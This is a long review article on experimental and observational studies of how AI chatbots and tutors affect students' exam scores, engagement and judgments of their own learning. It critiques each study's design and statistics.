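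Another explanation is that trouble in students' lives both lowered their scores and led them to use AI. Demombynes gives the example of parents leaving home to work elsewhere in China. The researchers' main argument against this is that large falls almost never happened without AI. In their whole sample, only five students lost more than 20 percent over six months while not using it. Demombynes accepts that such events probably played only a very minor role, but he expects the researchers to examine this further during peer review.

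But five is strangely low. Among thousands of teenagers followed for up to 30 months, illness, family trouble or loss of interest would probably have caused more falls of that size. The family incomes look odd too. About three-quarters of students came from families recorded as earning less than 1,000 yuan (roughly $140) a month, in a county that produces nearly $6,000 per person each year. Errors in the income data would not change the main estimate, which doesn't use income, but they would make the rest of the records less trustworthy.

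It seems likely that AI lowered exam scores in this county, since scores changed sharply after students started using it, county-wide exams showed a similar result, and scores fell more among heavy users. The size of the effect is much less certain. The best check would be a similar study by other researchers in another place, with dates of AI use taken from the chatbot companies' records instead of students' memories.

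### A study assistant at the University of Maryland

Most of the Chinese students chose their own general-purpose tools, but a university can offer a chatbot tailored to the course. The University of Maryland asked Jing Liu, who directs its Center for Educational Data Science and Innovation, to test one before giving it to all 40,000 of its students. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 30 instructors and 2,379 undergraduates in the autumn of 2025.

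The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses and randomly chose which would add the assistant to their course website. The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o model and drew on materials the instructor selected. Instructors could leave it in its standard mode, which answered questions directly, or switch it to a tutor mode, which guided students towards the answer.

In sections that taught exactly the same course, students with access to the assistant got final grades 0.37 SD lower than students without it. Their participation on the course website, measured by activities such as discussion posts, quizzes and submitted assignments, was 0.90 SD lower. A later version of the paper, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, reports a 0.29 SD loss in grades across all courses, which was not significant at the usual 5 percent level.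 The estimated loss was more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to college as for other students.

However, only about 15 percent of students with access to the assistant ever opened it, and about 40 percent of those had just one session, as Bartanen (2026) points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* Bartanen, an education professor, would have expected no effect from a tool with so few users and thinks one could reasonably dismiss the findings for that reason alone.

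A simple calculation supports this objection. If the assistant affected only the students who used it, and 15 percent of students in the matched sections did, their grades must have fallen by about 2.5 SD on average (0.37 ÷ 0.15). A drop that large would move a typical student to the bottom one percent of the class, in many cases after a single session. If the loss was real, most of it must have had another cause. Perhaps instructors taught differently once their course had an AI assistant, or students felt freer to use ChatGPT, but the trial provides little evidence for either explanation.

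Chance differences between instructors may be a better explanation. The researchers assigned instructors rather than individual students, so the trial was in some ways closer to an experiment on 30 people than on 2,379. If instructors' average grades typically differ by 0.4 SD because some are stricter or teach better, two random groups of 15 would differ by 0.29 SD or more about one time in twenty, even if the assistant did nothing. Comparing sections of the same course removes some of this variation but leaves fewer instructors to compare.

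Final grades are also a poor measure of what students can do alone. Instructors set their own assignments and marked them by their own standards, and students in both groups could use other chatbots for work at home. Grades may include credit for participation, in which case the two main findings partly overlap. The results would have been far more informative if both sections in each pair had taken the same exam without AI.

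This also shouldn't be treated as a test of tutoring. Only two instructors had the tutor mode on at the end of term. About 74 percent of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, 11 percent were for practice or test preparation, and fewer than 1 percent were for feedback on their own work.

In a smaller, semester-long comparison at UMass Amherst, the economist Christian Rojas taught two sections of the same course with the same lectures, assignments and exams. He encouraged 29 students in one section to use tools like ChatGPT, with guidance on how to do so, and barred 28 in the other from using AI. Exam scores and final grades did not differ measurably, although students in the AI section reported more engagement and confidence. With so few students, the comparison could easily have missed an effect of half a standard deviation in either direction.

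### Two years with Khanmigo in Tennessee

Khanmigo, Khan Academy's tutor, which encourages students to try a problem first, has had a longer and better test. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year randomised trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools that already held daily sessions for students who needed extra help with maths. In these sessions, randomly assigned students practised on Khan Academy with Khanmigo, which the researchers had set up to coach rather than give answers.

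Students assigned to Khanmigo gained 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. The researchers estimate a gain of 0.14 SD for a student who participated actively all year. A school might consider these gains worthwhile if the programme is cheap. But practice on Khan Academy without AI has produced similar gains, so most of the improvement may have come from the exercises and very little from the chatbot.

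One likely reason is that students rarely talked to Khanmigo. Although 96 percent tried it at least once, the typical student sent it a message on only a third of the days they practised. Even when students got something wrong during an exercise session, they wrote to Khanmigo just 17 percent of the time. Most messages were an answer or a click on a suggested question. The trial therefore provides good evidence about giving students Khanmigo in a supervised session, but much less about how well it teaches students who hold a proper conversation with it.

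### Getting students to use a tutor

Low use is an old problem with educational software. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, describes the "five-percent problem," a rule of thumb that only about 5 percent of students use a program as much as its makers recommend. A study that reports results only for those students can make a program look far more effective than it would be for a whole school. *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?*, an article from Stanford, describes a research brief that found many students don't engage with AI tutors. Adding human oversight increased engagement but not achievement.

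Goblins, a maths practice website with an AI tutor, did somewhat better. Jing Liu also led the Goblins study, which followed 6,000 middle-school students in Deer Valley, Arizona, during the 2025–26 school year. Teachers chose the problems, and students could get help by typing, drawing on a virtual whiteboard or talking to a cartoon version of their teacher. According to Barshay, half the students solved at least two problems a week. Those students scored 0.11 SD higher on a year-end maths test than similar students who used Goblins less or not at all.

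Accelerate, the nonprofit that commissioned the study, equated this difference with about three extra months of learning. But the study can't show that Goblins caused it, because more motivated students may have solved more problems. Some teachers also gave Goblins mainly to struggling students, which could hide a benefit, while others gave it to everyone or ignored it. Accelerate hopes to pay for a randomised trial.

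Two problems a week is also a low threshold. A more common recommendation for educational software is at least half an hour a week, and only 6 percent of students used Goblins that much. That is close to the roughly 5 percent of students who typically use such software as much as recommended.

Low use limits how much even a good tutor can raise a school's average scores. If a tutor raises scores by 0.25 SD for students who use it and only 15 percent do, the average gain across the school is about 0.04 SD. Many of the trials in earlier sections avoided this problem because researchers or teachers were watching. In Sierra Leone, for example, pupils used Gemini during their ordinary maths lessons.

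General-purpose chatbots have the opposite problem. In the Chinese county, four out of five students started using AI without any school programme encouraging it. Strömberg and colleagues report that most students preferred tools that gave quick answers, even though free or cheap AI tutors were available. They suggest giving more weight to in-person, closed-book exams, and asking parents and teachers to monitor how long students spend on homework instead of how well they score on it. Setting aside class time for a tutor can also help, but the Tennessee students had a session every day and still mostly didn't use the chatbot.

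## Does the result depend on the tool or on how students use it?

The result seems to depend on both the tool and how students use it, but the evidence about tools is better. Researchers can randomly assign students a tool, or a rule about when they may use it, and in some experiments these changes have affected scores, though not always as the researchers expected. Evidence about how students use a tool mostly comes from comparing students who chose to use it differently, and those students may already have differed in other ways.

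A common explanation is that a chatbot helps learning when it supports a student's thinking and harms learning when it replaces that thinking. This explanation draws heavily on the "crutch" account that Bastani and colleagues gave of the Turkish maths results. It contains two claims that need different evidence. The first is that a school can improve results by changing the tool, for example so that it withholds answers. The second is that a student can learn more from the same tool by asking for explanations instead of solutions.

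### Making students read first

Making students read the material before they can ask a chatbot about it might stop the chatbot from replacing their thinking. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) tested this rule on 334 students in a laboratory at the Technical University of Berlin. Everyone studied seven pages of an economics textbook for 25 minutes, then took a 25-question test without the book or AI. Some had only the textbook. Others also had a tutor based on GPT-4, either from the start or after ten minutes of reading.

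| Access to the tutor | Students | Minutes before first message | Messages sent | Score compared with textbook only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 112 | – | – | – |
| From the start | 102 | 5.7 | 6.1 | 0.34 SD higher |
| After ten minutes | 120 | 11.2 | 7.0 | 0.13 SD higher (not significant) |

The researchers had predicted that students who had to read first would do better than those with unrestricted access, but they scored 0.21 SD lower. The researchers call this difference significant in the abstract and, more accurately, marginal in the main text (p = 0.066). That p-value implies a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly zero to 0.42 SD in favour of unrestricted access. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that requiring students to read first did harm, but fairly good evidence that it had no large benefit.

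Students with unrestricted access typically read the book for almost six minutes before asking anything, and asked more as they went on. Those who had to wait sent a burst of messages as soon as the tutor opened, then fewer and fewer. Fischer and colleagues suggest that unrestricted access let students clear up confusion as it arose, while the others had to save up their questions. This is plausible, though the messages don't fit the idea of "supporting thinking" very well. A larger share of the messages from students with unrestricted access asked for summaries and other memory aids, and a smaller share asked for explanations of concepts. Both differences were about seven percentage points and could be due to chance.

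This experiment complicates the case for restrictions, but it tested only a rule about when students could use the tutor. Students had no practice problems, so the tutor could not do the work that the test would require of them. They also couldn't finish early, so they couldn't cut their study time as the ChatGPT users in Brazil did. Based on this experiment, a school could reasonably drop a compulsory reading period, but not a rule against giving out homework answers.

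The same access also seemed to help some students more than others. Those who cared least about being bored during the experiment gained 0.50 SD from the tutor, while the rest gained almost nothing. Fischer and colleagues consider such comparisons only suggestive, because they tested several characteristics and had few students in each group.

### Hints and a three-in-a-row rule in Tennessee

A tutor can also fail because students ignore it, as most users of Khanmigo did in the two-year Tennessee trial. One way around this is to have the tutor start the conversation. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues tried this in *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026) with NUMI, a maths practice website they built for the experiment. In March 2026, 6,997 middle-school students in and around Chattanooga used it for one lesson.

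NUMI's tutor offered hints before an attempt by giving the student a choice between two possible first steps. After a wrong answer, it led the student through the solution by asking questions. Its instructions were never to reveal the final answer. The paper does not name the model.

The researchers randomly assigned three things, independently of one another:

- whether students had the AI tutor or the same website without it, which still had videos, feedback and worked solutions
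- whether students had to get three questions in a row right before moving on
- which of two topics they practised

The three-in-a-row rule was meant to make the tutor more useful, because a student who just wanted to get past one question would still have to solve the next. About a week later, 6,327 students took a test in class, with two questions on the topic they had practised and two on the other topic.

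The clearest result came from the first exercise, which almost everyone reached. Among students who had to get three in a row, the AI tutor made this difference:

| Test question, about a week later | Without AI | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Topic the student had practised | 37.0% correct | 40.2% correct |
| Topic the student had not practised | 33.9% correct | 34.1% correct |

The gain on the practised topic was about 3 percentage points, or 0.07 SD, and was not quite significant (p = 0.065). Most students still got the question wrong. But practising without AI had raised scores by only about 3 points over not practising, so the tutor may have roughly doubled the small benefit of a single lesson. The tutor had almost no effect on this exercise without the three-in-a-row rule.

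On the two practised questions combined, students with AI scored about 2 points higher than students without it when the rule applied, and about 2 points lower when it did not. Neither difference was significant, but the contrast between them was. This suggests that the same tutor can work better under one rule than another. But this evidence is fragile, because the contrast was no longer significant when Oreopoulos and colleagues subtracted scores on the unpractised topic.

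Among students without AI, the rule nearly doubled the share who got three answers right in a row on the first exercise, from 30 to 58 percent, but students who had the rule did no better a week later than those who didn't. Some may have got three right through luck or repeated exposure to similar questions. A rule can make practice look more successful without producing more lasting knowledge.

The tutor also slowed students down. After a mistake, students with AI got their next attempt right 40 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for the others. But they took about eight minutes to reach their next correct answer, while the others took five, so they got through fewer questions in the lesson. The extra time may be worthwhile, but a short test on one lesson can't show whether students would learn more over a year.

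### Help on demand in chess

Restricting help had a clearer benefit in a chess experiment by Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani. They recruited 216 chess club members for 12 weeks of online training at home. All had trained for at least a year, and about half were 18 or younger, according to Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*.

In one experiment, all players of a game received automatic tips at important moments, and a randomly chosen group could also ask for help whenever they liked. Players who could ask for help improved by 30 percent, while those who had only the automatic tips improved by 64 percent, according to Knowledge at Wharton. The difference is large, though these percentages can't be compared directly with the standard deviation effects in other experiments.

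Both groups had the same basic program, and nobody had to use the extra help. Poulidis writes in INSEAD Knowledge that more control should in theory make students more engaged, but in practice they may come to depend on the help. Glessmer says the danger is that students get into the habit of asking for hints too early and too often, which leaves little time for productive struggle.

However, the program does not appear to have been an LLM tutor. The experiment's *Research platform overview* describes games against a chess engine, with extra help that revealed moves. The results are therefore about on-demand help in general, and players might have learned more from a chatbot that explained why a move was good.

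Students with more freedom scored higher in Berlin, but chess players improved less when they had it. This may be because chess players need to practise finding good moves, so showing them the move removes that practice, whereas a student who gets an explanation of a textbook page still has to understand it. This would fit the common explanation, as do the losses when GPT-4 solved maths problems in Turkey. Another possible reason is that the Berlin students had 25 minutes with the tutor and the chess players had three months, long enough to form a bad habit. These experiments can't separate the two reasons.

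### Better homework in a proof course

A study of students learning to write mathematical proofs contains both kinds of evidence, which are easy to confuse. In *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough*, Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026) tested the GPTutor system in a discrete mathematics course at an American university. They randomly assigned 155 students, of whom 145 finished the study, though the abstract gives the number of students as 148.

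GPTutor had two parts. One was a GPT-4o chatbot instructed to ask questions and give partial hints. The other was a proof reviewer, which commented on specific parts of a proof the student had written but did not allow conversation. Half the students got both parts after the first midterm, and the other half after the second.

While only the early group had access to GPTutor, its homework scores were 0.23 SD higher (p = 0.026). The advantage disappeared once everyone had access. On the second midterm, which students took without AI, the early group scored 2.3 points lower after adjustment for the first midterm, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13). Because students were randomly assigned to the groups, this is reasonable evidence that access improved homework scores without a clear benefit on the exam. Both groups could use other resources for homework, including other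 chatbots, so the experiment did not compare GPTutor with having no AI.

Two reviewers checked 80 sessions and agreed that the chatbot had always followed its instruction to withhold answers. But hints that solve the difficult part of a problem can still improve a student's homework more than their understanding.

Chen and colleagues then looked at how much each student used the two parts between the second and third midterms, when everyone had access. Students who used the chatbot more scored lower on the third midterm, by about 3 points for every 100 messages, even after adjustment for their second midterm scores and their confidence in their mathematical ability. Use of the proof reviewer did not predict exam scores. This evidence is observational because students chose how much to use each part, and Chen and colleagues warn against concluding that the chatbot caused the lower scores.

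### Heavier reliance and lower midterm scores

*Characterizing Students' LLM Usage Behaviors and Their Association with Learning* (Park, Orozco Vasquez and Conati, 2026) found a similar pattern in a course on reading and criticising research papers. The 68 students could use any LLM for weekly assignments if they reported how they had used it. They reported using tools including GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude and Google's NotebookLM. In the midterms, they did the same kinds of tasks without help.

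| Midterm | Students who had used an LLM | Students who had not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 71.2% | 79.6% |
| Second | 70.6% | 74.7% |
| Third | 80.5% | 82.2% |

Only the gap on the first midterm was statistically significant. Park and colleagues suggest that students learned to use LLMs in ways that did not hurt their exam results, and that the close match between the midterms and the assignments helped. Students who began with weaker reading skills may also have caught up for other reasons.

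Among the 23 users, those who used an LLM for at least half their assignments averaged 7 to 8 percent lower than lighter users on all three midterms. But there were only seven heavy users, and the researchers did not run a significance test. One heavy user asked only for summaries of the papers, and their scores fell from 65 to 48 to 38 percent. Another used LLMs for nearly everything except writing complete answers, and their scores rose from 69 to 72 to 79 percent. Two students are too few to show that how they used LLMs caused these changes.

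### Why struggling students can produce the same pattern

A student who finds a course difficult has more reason to ask for help. That student will also probably do worse on the exam, with or without a chatbot. The difference in scores between heavy and light users therefore combines two things:

measured difference = effect of the chatbot + difference that would have existed anyway

Suppose a chatbot has no effect on a class of 100 students. Half are struggling and would score 60 on the exam, while the other half would score 80. The struggling students use the chatbot more:

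| | Struggling students | Other students | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heavy users | 40 | 10 | 64 |
| Light users | 10 | 40 | 76 |

Heavy users score 12 points lower, although the chatbot did them no harm. If it had raised every heavy user's score by 5 points, they would still be 7 points behind. So a correlation like the one in the research-papers course could appear even if the chatbot helped.

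The proof course provides direct evidence of this kind of selection, because students who were less confident or had done worse on the second midterm used the chatbot more. Adjusting for these differences helps but may not remove them completely. For example, two students could both get 70 on the second midterm, and then one might get lost in the next topic. That student would send more messages and do worse on the third midterm, and neither could be predicted from the earlier score.

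Selection might also explain why only chatbot use predicted lower scores. Chen and colleagues suggest that the proof reviewer was safer because students had to write something first. But among equally confident students, those with lower scores on the second midterm used the chatbot more, while the proof reviewer showed no clear sign of this pattern. The chatbot may have attracted more struggling students. Randomly giving some students only the chatbot and others only the proof reviewer would be a much better test.

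Selection can also make a way of using AI look better than it is, so we can't tell from the Middlebury chat logs or the homework times in China how much a student would gain by changing habits. To find out, researchers could give every student the same chatbot and randomly assign how they use it. The small construction-engineering trial came close to doing this.

### What students ask for

Conversation logs can show whether students use a tutor as its designers intended, but not what they learned. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (Kobler, Clemson and colleagues, 2026) examined 500 conversations from four university courses. 400 were with optional tools designed to guide students, and 100 with an unrestricted assistant in a computer science course. GPT-5, which was not the tutor, classified the messages.

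Students mainly sought answers in 92 percent of conversations with the unrestricted assistant and 66.5 percent of those with the guided tools. They mainly explored ideas in 2 percent and 15.5 percent, respectively. The guided tools may have encouraged better questions, but they were used in different courses with different assignments, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of their design.

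Students can seek an answer and still be thinking. In a medical sciences course, one tool gave students past exam questions and then feedback. Its conversations scored about as low for exploration as those with the unrestricted assistant, even though students were testing themselves as their teachers intended. The categories are also hard to apply. Two people rating the same conversations chose the same category only 59 percent of the time.

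Strictness might backfire. Students in a biochemistry course used two chatbot tutors. One asked guiding questions but would give an answer if pressed. The other, which students used later in the semester, had instructions to give only guiding questions until a student showed understanding. On a scale from 0 to 1, students' resistance to guidance averaged 0.16 with the flexible tutor and 0.33 with the strict one. Kobler and colleagues note that tiredness and approaching exams may also have made students less patient. Almost 60 percent of the strict tutor's use that semester came in a single exam week.

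### Would a newer model change the result?

Most of these experiments used models that are well out of date as of December 2026. The table includes three experiments from earlier sections because the task and model together are more informative than the model alone.

| Experiment | Model | Effect on a test without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Turkish maths | GPT-4 | −0.19 SD with full answers, −0.01 SD with hints |
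| Berlin economics | GPT-4 | 0.34 SD from the start, 0.13 SD after required reading |
| Programmers learning Trio | GPT-4o | −0.74 SD |
| Proof course | GPT-4o chatbot plus proof reviewer | No clear difference |
| American adults, fractions (second version) | GPT-5 | −0.20 SD |

GPT-4 produced a loss in one experiment and a gain in another, so the model's ability can't be the whole explanation. The Berlin tutor could look up passages in the textbook, which may have affected its result, but the tasks were also very different. This small set of studies shows no clear trend from older to newer models, and any trend would be hard to trust because the students and tests changed too.

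A more accurate chatbot is safer to learn from, but it also gives students more reason to copy its answers. It might teach faster too. Oreopoulos and colleagues suggest that faster teaching could reduce the extra time they found students needed with NUMI and leave more time for later questions, though they have not tested this.

In the research-papers course, one student gave an LLM the paper and the assignment's format and asked it to complete the work. As models get better at this, students have less need to check and correct the result. The loss in the Chinese county shrank while models were improving, but better models may not have been the reason.

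A direct test would randomly assign students to an older or newer model for the same lesson, with the same instructions, and test them later without AI. None of these experiments did that. Such a test would also need to track what students used outside the lesson, because withholding answers has limited effect if students can get them from another chatbot.

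## Do students know how much they have learned?

Students often misjudge how much they have learned, but chatbots don't consistently make the problem worse. In some experiments, people who studied with a chatbot thought they had learned more than their test scores justified. In others, they judged their learning about as accurately as people who studied without one, or underestimated it. The results differ partly because researchers asked different questions. A student can enjoy using a chatbot and want to use it again without believing it taught them much.

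### Four questions that researchers ask

| What the question measures | A typical question | What the answer can show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enjoyment | Did you enjoy studying this way? | Whether studying was pleasant |
| Preference | Which of these methods would you choose? | What the student may do next time |
| Perceived learning | How well do you understand the topic, from 1 to 5? | Whether one group feels more knowledgeable than another |
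| Predicted score | What percentage of the questions will you get right? | How wrong the student was, once they take the test |

A student with an essay due the next day may prefer the quicker method while knowing that it teaches less, so preferences don't reliably show how much students think they have learned. Ratings of understanding measure this better but, unlike predicted scores, can't be compared directly with test results.

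Students can misjudge how well they will score overall, or which topics they know best. Suppose Ana predicts 80, 70 and 60 percent on three topics and gets 60, 50 and 40. She is 20 points too optimistic about each topic, but she knows which one she understands least. Ben predicts 40, 50 and 60 and gets 60, 50 and 40. His average prediction is exactly right, but he would revise the topic he already knows best.

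Psychologists use "absolute accuracy" to mean how close a student's estimate of their learning is to what they have actually learned, and "relative accuracy" to mean how well the student can rank topics by how much they have learned. Klopukh (2026) explains in *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Generated Study Tools on Learning and Metacomprehension* that absolute accuracy helps a student decide whether to keep studying, and relative accuracy helps them decide what to study first. The calibration gap measures only absolute accuracy.

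### Notes and a chatbot in English schools

The best evidence that students can prefer a method that teaches them less comes from a study in seven schools in England. In *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory*, Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues recruited 405 pupils aged 14 and 15 and analysed results from 344 of them. Each pupil spent 10 to 15 minutes on each of two short history passages, one on apartheid and one on the Cuban Missile Crisis. They studied one passage with a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. For the other, about half took notes, and the rest took notes and used the chatbot.

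Three days later, the pupils took a surprise test. The table compares their scores with those they got after using the chatbot alone.

| Part of the test | Notes | Chatbot and notes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facts stated in the passage | 0.44 SD higher | 0.13 SD higher |
| Comprehension | 0.38 SD higher | 0.14 SD higher |
| Writing down everything they remembered | 0.21 SD higher | No clear difference |

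Kreijkes and colleagues calculated effect sizes by dividing the average difference between each pupil's two scores by the spread of those differences, but the usual formula gives similar figures. When tested on facts, pupils averaged 10.8 out of 20 after taking notes and 8.8 after using the chatbot. Combining notes with the chatbot may have helped less because some pupils let the chatbot write their notes. For a quarter of them, more than 70 percent of the three-word sequences in their notes also appeared in the chatbot's replies.

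Pupils who had tried both the chatbot and note-taking rated the chatbot 0.68 points more enjoyable on a five-point scale (0.48 SD). They also rated it 0.41 points more helpful for understanding and learning the passage (0.33 SD), although they had learned less of the passage with it. Forty-two percent preferred the chatbot, 27 percent preferred notes, and the rest had no preference or weren't sure. The paper's abstract says that "most students" preferred the chatbot, but fewer than half did.

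However, when the same pupils rated how well they had done with each method, the average ratings were identical. They hadn't noticed that taking notes worked better, but they didn't believe that they had done better with the chatbot either. They didn't predict their scores, so the experiment can't show whether they were overconfident.

The students may have been right about the chatbot when they rated it, just after studying. They weren't tested until three days later, so the chatbot could have helped them understand the passage at first without helping them remember it. Some also asked about things the passage didn't cover, such as why America feared communism, and may have learned something the test didn't measure.

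The comparison also favoured notes in one respect, because about half of the pupils often or always took notes when they studied, while only about 15 percent used an LLM that regularly. Since nobody simply read a passage, the experiment can't show whether the chatbot was better or worse than reading alone.

Pupils' preferences sometimes matched their results. Among those who tried the chatbot both with and without notes, half preferred the combination and 16 percent preferred the chatbot alone. Pupils also learned slightly more with the combination.

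### High ratings and lower scores

In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026) compared four chatbots and found a mismatch between users' confidence and their competence. They randomly assigned 85 students and recent graduates of European universities to a standard chatbot or one of three designed to make people think. The first of these three asked users to explain its answers in their own words, the second raised counterarguments, and the third gave hints.

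In one task, participants spent 6 to 8 minutes learning an academic concept, then rated their understanding and answered an open question, which a researcher graded. Users of the standard chatbot rated their understanding 4.65 out of 5 but scored only 1.90 out of 3. Those who had to explain the answers back rated their understanding lower (4.32) but scored higher (2.36).

These numbers are suggestive, but a rating of 4.65 out of 5 isn't a prediction of a 93 percent score. Someone can follow an explanation and still leave out a detail the grader wanted. With about 21 people in each group, the difference in scores on this task could also be due to chance (p = 0.16 across the four groups).

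The results were clearer in a second task, a puzzle about weighing coins. Users of the standard chatbot averaged 1.40 out of 4, and those who got hints scored 1.14 standard deviations higher (p = 0.002). This supports the claim that the chatbot's design affected performance, but it is weaker evidence about whether the design affected confidence. In the paper's tables, four of the six comparisons of perceived understanding have the same statistics as the comparisons of graded answers. That looks like a copying error, so it is unclear whether the groups' ratings differed.

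Everyone in this experiment used a chatbot. People who had spent the same few minutes with a textbook might have been just as confident and scored no better. Eleftheriou and colleagues also recruited partly through personal networks and tested people only once, straight after each task.

A fairer test of whether LLMs inflate perceived learning needs a group without one. Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting (2024), in *AI Meets the Classroom*, had such a group in their experiments on learning to program. At the end, participants rated how much they had learned on a five-point scale. The researchers combined two of the experiments and estimated an equation of roughly this form:

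perceived learning = baseline + b × (1 with an LLM, 0 without) + c × (final score − starting score) + other factors

Among people whose scores had improved equally, those who used an LLM felt they had learned more than those who did not (b > 0, p = 0.044).

Adjusting for test gains makes this result more convincing than a simple comparison of ratings, but it still has two weaknesses. Tests measure learning imperfectly, so the adjustment removes only part of the influence of real learning. If the LLM users had learned more than the test detected, their higher ratings would have been partly justified. The result also only compares the groups with each other, so people with an LLM may have overestimated their learning, or people without one may have underestimated theirs.

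### Students who were too modest

*Beyond Access* (Amanlou, Amou-Jafari and colleagues, 2026) reports almost the opposite result from a four-week summer statistics course at the University of Tehran. All the students watched the same lectures and did the same practice assignments. One group practised without an LLM, another could use one freely, and a third used the same LLM after training in how to ask for reasoning and hints instead of answers. Two weeks after the last quiz, everyone took a final exam without help.

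The students also rated their understanding of the course from 1 to 10. The researchers multiplied this rating by 10 and subtracted the exam score.

| How students practised | Self-rating | Exam score | Gap | Correlation between rating and score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without an LLM | 64 | 56 | +8 | 0.75 |
| Unrestricted LLM | 48 | 56 | −8 | 0.25 |
| LLM with guidance | 74 | 70 | +4 | 0.90 |

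The first two groups did equally well on the exam, but students who had used the LLM freely rated themselves 16 points lower. The difference was larger for the last topic before the exam. Students without an LLM overestimated their quiz score by 17 points, while those with unrestricted access underestimated theirs by 14. Perhaps the LLM users knew how much of their practice work the chatbot had done. The programmers who learned Trio with AI also rated their learning lower than the others did.

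These ratings weren't predicted scores, so it is hard to say whether any group was overconfident. But if all three groups used the scale in the same way, the difference between them still counts against the idea that chatbots generally make students overconfident.

Although the average self-rating in the group with unrestricted access was cautious, individual students' ratings correlated only weakly with how well they did (0.25). That correlation comes from only 12 students, and a standard calculation gives a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.4 to 0.7. Their ratings might therefore have been useless or nearly as informative as those of the students without an LLM.

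There are other reasons to be cautious about the results of Amanlou and colleagues, who analysed only 37 of the 50 students they had assigned to groups. They assigned students by hand, to balance earlier scores, rather than at random. They also moved four students between the two LLM groups based on how they had used the chatbot. The guided group's better results may therefore reflect the kind of student who follows advice as well as the advice itself.

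*Generative AI-Assisted Learning* (Lepennetier, Fleury and colleagues, 2026) tested for an "illusion of knowledge", defined as the difference between students' judgments after learning and their test scores. Engineering and computer-science students learned how wind turbines work from an 18-page document, from a conversation with a chatbot, or from a chatbot after first trying to explain the subject to themselves. The way they studied had only a weak effect on the illusion. The effect was not statistically significant for memorised material, and the researchers found none for transfer.

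The clearest finding of the wind-turbine study was that students who tried to explain the subject before using the chatbot did worse on the transfer questions than either of the other groups, especially if they knew little about it beforehand. Explaining did help in the four-chatbot experiment, but those participants explained an answer they had just read, while the wind-turbine students started with little to explain. If the difference is real, self-explanation doesn't help at every point in a lesson.

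### Re-reading can cause overconfidence too

Klopukh's thesis is especially useful because it measured enjoyment, perceived learning and predicted scores separately. It describes an experiment with 273 undergraduates at the University of Maryland, who read six passages on subjects such as volcanoes and monetary policy. For each one, they rated their understanding and predicted their score on a 100-question test. They then spent five more minutes on each passage in one of three ways:

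- They read it again.
- They reviewed it alongside an outline that ChatGPT had written.
- They reviewed it alongside a similar outline with 20 blanks, choosing a word or phrase for each from four options.

After this, they made new predictions and took a test of 13 questions per passage. The table gives averages across the six passages.

| How students studied | Prediction after first reading | Prediction after studying | Actual score |
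| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read again | 60% | 66% | 54% |
| Plain ChatGPT outline | 59% | 67% | 52% |
| ChatGPT outline with blanks | 60% | 60% | 54% |

The three groups' scores did not clearly differ. Five more minutes of re-reading or reviewing a plain outline raised students' predicted scores by 6 or 7 points, leaving them 11 to 15 points too optimistic. Students who filled in blanks in an outline did not raise their predictions and were only about 6 points too optimistic. Being unsure which word to choose may have reminded them of what they didn't know, even though they could look up the answer in the passage on the screen.

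Students were not clearly more overconfident after the plain outline than after re-reading. Without the re-reading group, researchers might have attributed the overconfidence to ChatGPT, although it also occurs when students re-read an ordinary text.

Students in the re-reading group also misjudged which topic they knew better. They predicted 66 percent on volcanoes and 60 percent on monetary policy, but they scored 40 percent on volcanoes and 58 percent on monetary policy. Many of them would have revised monetary policy when they needed more work on volcanoes, a mistake that can't be seen from the average gap between predicted and actual scores.

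To measure this kind of error, Klopukh compared how each student ranked the passages with how they scored on them. Six passages make 15 possible pairs, and the formula is

relative accuracy = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) ÷ 15

A score of 1 means a perfect ranking, and guessing would give about 0. Students who re-read or used the plain outline averaged 0.21 for their final predictions, and those who filled in blanks averaged 0.35. If there are no ties, 0.21 means students ranked about nine of every 15 pairs of passages in the right order, and 0.35 means about ten. All three groups were poor at telling which passages they knew best.

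The outline with blanks probably caused little of this difference, because its users already averaged 0.34 before they saw it. An analysis that adjusted for this head start still favoured them, but the evidence was weak. The outline's effect on overconfidence was much clearer.

Students' opinions of the outlines also show how far enjoyment can differ from perceived learning. In the re-reading group, 22 percent said they had enjoyed their method, compared with 76 percent for the plain outline and 56 percent for the one with blanks. But the groups gave similar ratings of how much their method had helped them answer the test questions, which matched their similar scores. They were about equally willing to use their method again. These students had just taken the test, which may have made them more realistic.

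The students never talked to ChatGPT, because Klopukh had prepared the outlines in advance. They took the test in the same session in which they studied. A chatbot that answers a student's own questions might affect confidence differently, so the experiment is better evidence about AI-written study materials than about LLM tutors.

### Judging work done with ChatGPT

In a widely reported experiment on ChatGPT and overconfidence, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 American adults 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test (*AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*). Participants had ChatGPT open beside every problem and had to send it at least one message each time. Afterwards, they estimated that they had solved 16.5 problems on average, but they had solved only 13.0. The experiment did not measure learning.

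Participants misjudged how well they did with ChatGPT's help by 3.5 problems, or 17.5 percentage points. They never took a test without ChatGPT, so the experiment can't show what they had learned or whether they misjudged that too. To find out, the researchers would have had to take ChatGPT away, ask for a new prediction, and give everyone new problems.

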